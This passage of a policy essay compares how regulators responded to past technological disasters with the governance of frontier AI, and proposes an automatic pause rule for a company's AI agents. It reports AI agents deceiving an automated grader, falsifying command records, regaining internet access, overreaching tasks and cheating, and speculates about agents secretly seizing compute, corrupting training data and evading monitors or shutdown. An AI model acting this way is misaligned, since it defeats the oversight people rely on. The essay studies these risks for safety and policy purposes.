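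Independent investigations do seem to help controls target the actual cause of a failure. A company that misdiagnoses its own failure can build a durable control against the wrong problem. When AECL investigated the Hamilton overdose itself, it redesigned a switch that may never have failed. The 2020 certification law, by contrast, requires manufacturers to disclose the kind of information that investigators found Boeing had withheld about MCAS.

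### Controls that cost money every year

A third comparison comes from the flash crash, after which the same regulator ordered both trading pauses and the Consolidated Audit Trail for the same industry. The pauses were cheap and began within weeks, while the expensive audit trail took ten years to start collecting brokers' data. The two differed in more than cost, since the audit trail was also harder to build and drew objections about privacy.

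Regulators can require a safeguard even when industry has resisted its cost. Boeing had worked hard to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for the MAX, but the FAA required it after the crashes. Companies may also fail to adopt a fix that they all have an interest in. Every large broker had a reason to avoid a loss like Knight's $460 million, yet in December 2025 FINRA was still finding brokers without reasonable limits on their orders.

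Cost may matter most after attention fades. Several of the controls that shrank had required continued spending on people or paperwork. NASA cut its safety staff, the SEC stopped collecting some of the audit trail's customer data, and the highway safety regulator stopped requiring reports of minor automated-car crashes to reduce the burden on companies. A hardware interlock keeps working after a budget cut, and once the manufacturer has paid for it, removing it takes more effort than leaving it in.

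### Second failures and near misses

A second failure soon after the first can prompt reform that the first did not. This happened with the MAX and also in Tyler, where the same operator made the same correction and saw the same error message three weeks after the first failure, which gave Hager two events to compare.

Repetition alone does little to bring about reform. Police have kept arresting people after false facial recognition matches, and the Therac-25 had already injured three patients elsewhere before the first overdose in Tyler. Nohrstedt and colleagues also found no link between the number of disasters and reform. In the cases where repeated failures did change minds, people recognized them as the same failure, and the second ruled out the explanation they had accepted for the first. The hospital staff in Yakima did not know that their first patient's burns were a repetition,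 because AECL had assured the hospital that no similar injuries had occurred.

Near misses should give organizations another chance to fix a problem, because they reveal it without harming anyone. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people judge them. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a mission that succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed. NASA employees and contractors judged the managers the same way students did.

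In a second set of experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt in less danger at the same odds, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A safe outcome justifies only a little reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks a machine is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 10 uses or 1 in 100. After one safe use, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 percent to about 48 percent.

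Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency after near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters, like the general public, chose less insurance if they had been through a near miss. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a separate study of 142 pilots, who treated close calls much like flights where nothing had gone wrong.

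How people describe a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined decisions about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. Visible harm helps people see a near miss as vulnerable. In one experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who learned of a near miss without any damage became more optimistic and prepared less for a hurricane, but those who also learned of some obvious harm did not prepare less.

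Several of the cases closely match the pattern that visible damage tends to prompt action. The Alaska Airlines door plug left a hole in the side of the aircraft when it blew out, and the FAA acted the next day. The Lion Air jet that an off-duty pilot helped save in October 2018 looked undamaged when it landed, and it took off again with the same faulty sensor. The nozzle joint that Thiokol took apart in 1985 fits the pattern less well. Its primary ring was visibly and badly burned, but managers had been seeing burned rings for years and kept waiving the launch constraint.

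The experiments also leave out much of how organizations make decisions. They mostly record the choice one person makes soon after reading about an imagined situation. In a company, engineers and managers argue over what a near miss meant, and some of them have a schedule to keep. Dillon points out that researchers still need to study how people who drew opposite lessons from near misses decide together.

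### Learning from failure and forgetting it

People who draw the wrong lesson from near misses may still learn from outright failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, they kept 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

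Even at the higher figure, an organization that continued to lose 11 percent of a lesson each year would lose half of it in six years and keep only about 14 percent after 17 years, roughly the time between the losses of Challenger and Columbia.

The finding may be partly an artifact of the statistical method. Researchers usually predict the result of each attempt from the running totals of past successes and failures. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this method on randomly generated data in which each attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing and nobody learned anything. The method regularly indicated strong learning from failure.

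This happens because the number of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the number of past successes climbs, and every such stretch ends in a failure by definition. A long run of successes therefore appears to raise the risk of failure, and the start of a new run after a failure appears to show that people learned from it.

Bennett and Snyder also tried the method on American liver transplants, where the apparent learning was about half as large as in comparable random data. They then used about 112,000 transplants between 1989 and 2011 to test more directly whether patients did better when the previous patient at the same center had died within a day of surgery. They found no direct evidence of this. If anything, those patients were about 70 percent more likely to die within a day, though that estimate is very imprecise.

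They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that used the standard method, but they did not reanalyze its launch data, and they accept that extra variables may reduce the problem in such studies. The difference between transplants and rockets could also matter, because a failed launch usually stops the program and starts an inquiry, whereas a surgical team may operate again within days. The launch study is therefore consistent with the redesign of the shuttle's booster, but it is not strong evidence that organizations in general learn from failure.

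The evidence for organizational forgetting is stronger. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that a serious error makes an organization focus more on safety and less on its other goals, and that this focus fades until another error restores it. They developed the theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents, which therefore can't also count as a test of it, and then tested it on drug companies.

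UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards they applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. This caution declined over time, which the researchers attribute to staff turnover, reorganizations, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors.

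These figures measure what companies paid attention to, not how safe their drugs were. Regulators may also have required some of the extra testing, in which case it declined simply because the companies had finished it. But both the figures and the cases suggest that a control that depends on managers continuing to care will probably weaken within a few years, even if they were sincere at the start. Outside pressure can slow this down, and the researchers name government agencies and the media among its sources. The agencies are likely to be more reliable, since reporters move on to other stories.

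The speed of a response may also have lasting effects. *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* presents a theoretical model in which the delay before an organization responds to one error influences how well it learns from later ones. This would favor regulators who act as quickly as the SEC did in 2010, though quick rules may not be good ones.

### The risk-regulation reflex

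Critics of regulation use the term "risk-regulation reflex" for governments' tendency to answer public outrage after a disaster with hasty rules that cost more than they are worth or make things worse. Nohrstedt and colleagues note that pressure to "do something" can produce rushed and disproportionate policies. Surminski and co-authors similarly worry that adopting whatever measures were ready after Sandy could distract New York from the full range of risks it faced.

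If the critics are right, durability can be a fault, because inspectors and penalties can keep a bad rule doing harm for decades. The five tests don't fully protect against this, because a rule can bind people, survive and be enforced while addressing the wrong danger. Stock exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, and 22 years later the lowest trigger was still too high to stop trading during the flash crash. NASA's high-pressure leak test was worse, since it blew holes in the putty that shielded the seals from hot gas, and engineers kept using the test.

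Regulators do better to act before they are certain why a system failed, because some failures never get an agreed explanation and others kill people in the meantime. The SEC acted quickly but provisionally. It approved the 2010 trading pauses as a trial, replaced them when single mistaken trades kept halting trading in healthy stocks, and ran the replacement as another trial for six years. That gave the exchanges time to find and fix the problems of August 2015 before the rule became permanent. China's stock exchanges introduced their market-wide circuit breaker without a trial, and the regulator suspended it after four days of trading.

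A control can last without a trial. The Therac-25's interlocks and the redesigned MCAS never had one, although engineers tested both before anyone relied on them. A trial is also informative only if the control operates often enough. Shares hit their price limits regularly, which gave the exchanges plenty to study. Airliners almost never crash, so a six-year trial of the 2020 certification law could easily have ended without showing whether it prevented anything. For rare disasters, reviewers would have to rely on inspections, simulations and reports of near misses.

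Trials also carry a political risk, because an industry that dislikes a rule could wait for it to expire after the public has lost interest. The first trading pauses would have lapsed in December 2010 if the exchanges had not asked for more time. The court's power to enforce Detroit's settlement will end in 2028 even if the police still need oversight. A rule that stays in force until someone decides to end it, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence, would be harder to abandon quietly and just as easy to correct.

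## What carries over to frontier AI, and what does not

For years, some AI policy researchers expected governments to regulate the most advanced models only after a warning shot showed how dangerous those models could be. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the partial meltdown of a US nuclear reactor in 1979. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably the closest thing to one so far. The older cases give some idea of what follows such an event, but some of their lessons apply less well to AI models because they differ from airliners and radiation machines.

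### Whether warning shots lead to action

The hopeful view is that a visible incident makes an abstract danger concrete. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed as science fiction the idea of AI models acting against their users' intentions. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, said the attack should be a wake-up call because nobody had intended it and no human had taken part. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, doubted that one incident would lead to regulation by itself but thought it would add to earlier alarms.

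One of those alarms had already changed policy. The Trump administration took office intending to remove AI rules, but after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, the government briefly put export controls on it and a related model. It lifted them once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. The essay *Warning shots* gives an older example. Americans knew about Soviet science before the Sputnik satellite, but they grasped its significance only after the launch, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik is an awkward precedent for caution, though, because the United States responded by trying harder to win the race.

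*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) makes the best-known case for doubt. After COVID-19, Nate Soares had urged people worried about AI to practice on the easier problem of persuading governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Few scientists wanted to do this research, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people, yet Soares thought the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing". AI would be harder because enormous commercial interests favor building it and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

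A commenter identified as Daniel K. replied that a government can fail at one task and still manage a harder one, so COVID was only one example. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the post, others pointed to tracking asteroids and fixing computers before the year 2000 as cases where governments acted before any disaster. One person with policy experience said that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, which would make 2022 too early to judge. Another thought a warning shot might change what AI companies did even if governments did nothing.

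The reply about companies has held up well so far. OpenAI changed its practices within weeks of the attack, while Congress mostly introduced bills. But those changes were voluntary, and the older cases give little reason to expect voluntary changes to last.

Soares's comparison is also better evidence about bans than about smaller controls. One commenter recalled a finding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", and many people want AI. But reforms can stop short of a ban, as the trading pauses did with fast trading and the 2020 certification law did with the 737 MAX. A government that can't stop a profitable technology may still be able to impose a reporting rule on it. Soares thinks the danger calls for much more than that.

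Whether an event counts as a warning shot also depends on who interprets it. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can alarm one person and look to another like a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. The experts who spoke to Kahn and Forlini in July reached different conclusions. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected a failure of controls in OpenAI's testing lab, whereas Hobbhahn saw evidence that society does not know how to build such agents safely. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted unrestricted open models, because the safeguards on closed ones can block legitimate defensive work. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models.

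*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions an event must meet to lead to effective action. The July attack meets several of them, since it was sudden, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, and legislators had proposals ready. It does worse on two others. The event has to make a strong impression, and this one injured nobody. It also has to turn people against further AI development, but the attack created demand for better AI to defend against other AI. The essay also warns of "frog boiling", in which people get used to each new level of danger. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026), J. B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the attack a potential turning point, but said the government's initial response was strikingly weak.

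### Why this may be the clearest warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, said it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get for loss of control" at the end of a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Her reason was that the agents were in an unusual middle ground, able to carry out a long and sophisticated project but seemingly uninterested in hiding it from people. They put their effort into deceiving an automated grader.

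Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to humans, perhaps because companies will use human judgments in training. Such agents might secretly take over computing power inside a company or corrupt the data used to train its next models. There would then be no outside victim to raise the alarm. If the agents also damaged the activity logs and no longer reasoned in English, investigators might have to ask another AI model what had happened, with no way to check its answer.

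She expects future failures to be worse, but her claim here is about how visible they will be. She also has a stake in the argument, since METR carries out this kind of investigation and she used the end of the interview to recruit for METR, but that doesn't make her wrong. She may underestimate how many clumsy agents will still be in use after more careful ones appear. The clumsy ones could keep causing obvious accidents, although companies might dismiss these as problems with inferior products.

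### Four differences from older technologies

A repaired Therac-25 stayed repaired, and airlines still fly versions of an aircraft first certified in 1967, but AI companies replace their best models within months, so a fix made for one model may soon protect nobody. Withdrawing a model can also make its failure harder to understand. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the July attack, and Cotra regrets this because researchers can no longer rerun it under different conditions to learn why it behaved as it did. Without knowing that, the company could try another training method and get a model that merely doesn't show the same problem.

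Controls outside the model stay useful for longer. Limit up-limit down has applied to every trading program that firms have used since 2013. Similarly, METR argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of each model at its release, and it has tried this with four companies. External controls still have to keep up with more capable models. The July agents, for example, regained internet access on the day OpenAI finished its repairs.

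The cause of a failure may also be a learned tendency that nobody can find in the code. AECL's engineers could point to the variable that rolled over to zero, but nobody can point to such a cause among the numbers inside an AI model. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and changed the spacecraft. According to the essay, AI companies instead retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare.

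Cotra explains how retraining can make matters worse. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training exercises, a monitor catches 90 of them, and the company deletes those 90. The other ten still earn a reward, so the model learns to cheat in the ways the monitor misses. Cotra would prefer companies to fix the exercises that rewarded cheating, and perhaps return to a version of the model from before the problem began. She calls these ideas hypotheses.

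People can study a model's tendency without finding its cause, as Anthropic did when it reran its worst incident in simulation. Blocking a harmful action takes even less understanding, as the stock market's trading pauses showed. So the difficulty of finding the cause hinders repairing a model more than containing it.

Future systems may leave investigators less readable evidence. In July, some agents replaced the record of a command they had run with a fake one, but left intact the written reasoning in which they had described what they were about to do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, warned on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind the warning, Taylor,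 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Records that an agent cannot reach would still be useful, as Hugging Face's were in July. UK AISI had a smaller incident when staff accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to pass. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. Records and alerts like these can show what an agent did, but they are much less helpful for working out why.

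The most serious difference is that some AI failures might allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people would not make the sort of mistake that would let people stop it in time. Useful warnings would therefore have to come from weaker systems, and companies could dismiss those as problems that a smarter model would solve. On this view, the usual cycle of accident, investigation and reform breaks down for the most capable systems, where it is needed most.

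*Preparing for a warning shot* responds that early arguments about AI assumed things would go quite suddenly from apparently fine to lost, which looks less likely given how AI has developed. The July attack supports this view, since it was a serious failure that everyone survived. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) similarly judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without permission in that period, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier operations to become much more plausible within months.

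None of this shows that lessons from weaker systems will work on much stronger ones. We can't settle the question from the older cases, because in all of them people were still around afterward to investigate and change the rules. Controls against a failure that would leave nobody able to do that would have to be shown to work in drills and smaller emergencies.

### Whether misbehavior by AI agents is already routine

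In May 2026, METR published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 cases in which AI agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. It graded each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every case. But two months later, the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their records.

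The count of 44 incidents doesn't measure how common such behavior is, because METR picked the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests, and companies decide what to make public. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the incidents, which may reflect the company's openness more than its models' conduct. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each grade of severity, and seven of the incidents involved that model.

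Other evidence suggests that cheating on difficult work was common. METR's progress report states that agents "routinely" deceived people or overreached on hard tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, reports that METR found cheating in 16 percent of successful runs on its hardest tasks. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

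Vaughan's normalization of deviance describes misbehavior that people have come to accept, not misbehavior that is merely frequent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her term to AI in an essay in December 2025. Willison (2025) discussed the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a costly and well-publicized disaster. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model will read.

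In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) look for four conditions that preceded earlier disasters: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, structural secrecy, and outside oversight that has lost its independence. They see all four at the leading AI companies. They regard the loss of independent oversight as perhaps the most advanced, because companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

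The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. The same evidence would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and the AI industry talks about its risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. To distinguish normalization from learning, the paper proposes comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy. If the rules loosen when a competitor gets ahead, that suggests normalization, while changes that follow new safety findings suggest learning. The paper leaves this test to future research.

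An organization can be open about a failure and still come to accept it. NASA kept records of O-ring damage even as it set a level of damage it would allow. An AI company would be doing something similar if it set an acceptable rate of escape attempts by its models, then raised that rate after each release that passed without trouble.

OpenAI's long pause in training suggests that it did not treat the July attack as routine. Before the attack, the staff handling the July outage understood too little to have accepted any failure as normal. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's written account, their repairs accidentally wiped the agents' message board.

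### A price limit for AI agents

Limit up-limit down has one of the best records of any control discussed so far. A company could try to design a similar control for the agents it runs internally, such as the hypothetical version below.

| Part of the rule | US share prices | A company's AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The price of a stock | Attempts to go beyond permitted limits, graded by severity |
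| Trigger | A price at the edge of a band around the recent average | One severe attempt, or too many lesser ones |
| Authority | Exchanges' computers, under a plan the SEC approved | An automatic system, with limits that an outside body approves |
| Restart | An auction to find a new price | Evidence of safety, reviewed by someone outside the team |

METR's scale could serve as the measure. It has four grades, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people actively trying to investigate the agent or shut it down.

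The trigger should be a fixed ceiling rather than a moving average like the stock market's. Suppose agents cross a minor boundary in 20 of every 10,000 runs, and the rate grows by 10 percent a day. A rule that stops work when the rate reaches twice the average of the previous seven days would never trip, because each day's rate would be only about 1.4 times that average. After 30 days the rate would be about 350 in 10,000. A fixed ceiling of 40 would trip on the eighth day. Stock markets need moving limits because share prices are supposed to change, but a moving limit on misbehavior would treat a gradual increase as normal.

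False alarms make it impractical to stop a whole test after every severe alert. If a monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one agent in 1,000, a test with 30,000 agents will produce about 30 false alarms. If each one stopped every agent, staff would soon resent the alerts or ignore them. The system could instead pause only the agent that triggered the alert and cut its outside connections, then stop the whole test if several agents that can communicate with each other trigger alerts.

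It should do this before anyone reviews the alert. OpenAI now gives staff half an hour to check a severe alert. If the attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, the agents averaged about 150 actions every half hour.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that the authority to halt a system be independent of the authority to release it. An automatic pause would help, but managers could still raise the threshold when it became inconvenient, as Citigroup's staff did with a trading limit in 2020. This would be harder if an outside body had to approve such changes. No such body exists for AI agents, although Kahn and Forlini mention a proposal for an AI industry regulator modeled on FINRA.

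Restarting a paused agent would take longer than restarting trading on an exchange, because a five-minute break gives traders time to think but would not change the agent. Barkett and colleagues want companies to produce positive evidence of safety before each new stage. For a paused agent, that could mean identifying what triggered the pause and repeating the task with no outside connections. A promise to retrain the model would not be enough, for the reasons Cotra gives.

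The analogy fails in several places. A share price is a public number that comes from actual trades, while the severity of an agent's behavior is a judgment, often made by another AI model that the agent may be able to mislead. Traders can manipulate prices too, but they can't easily deceive an exchange about what the current price is. The July agents also spent days investigating their grader, so future agents might learn where the limit is and stay just below it.

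Harm done before a pause is also harder to reverse with AI agents than in trading. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, but nobody can make an attacker forget a stolen password. And while a market-wide circuit breaker stops every trader, an AI company that pauses its agents may find that its competitors continue, which gives it a reason to set the threshold for pausing too high.

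The comparison with stock exchanges works better for testing. Shares reach their price limits often enough for exchanges to study the results and adjust the rule, and minor cheating by AI agents seems common enough for AI companies to do the same. A company could run its system for stopping agents on small violations for several months, publish how often it stopped harmless work, and correct it before relying on it in an emergency. Success with small violations would not prove that the system could stop an agent that was trying to evade it.
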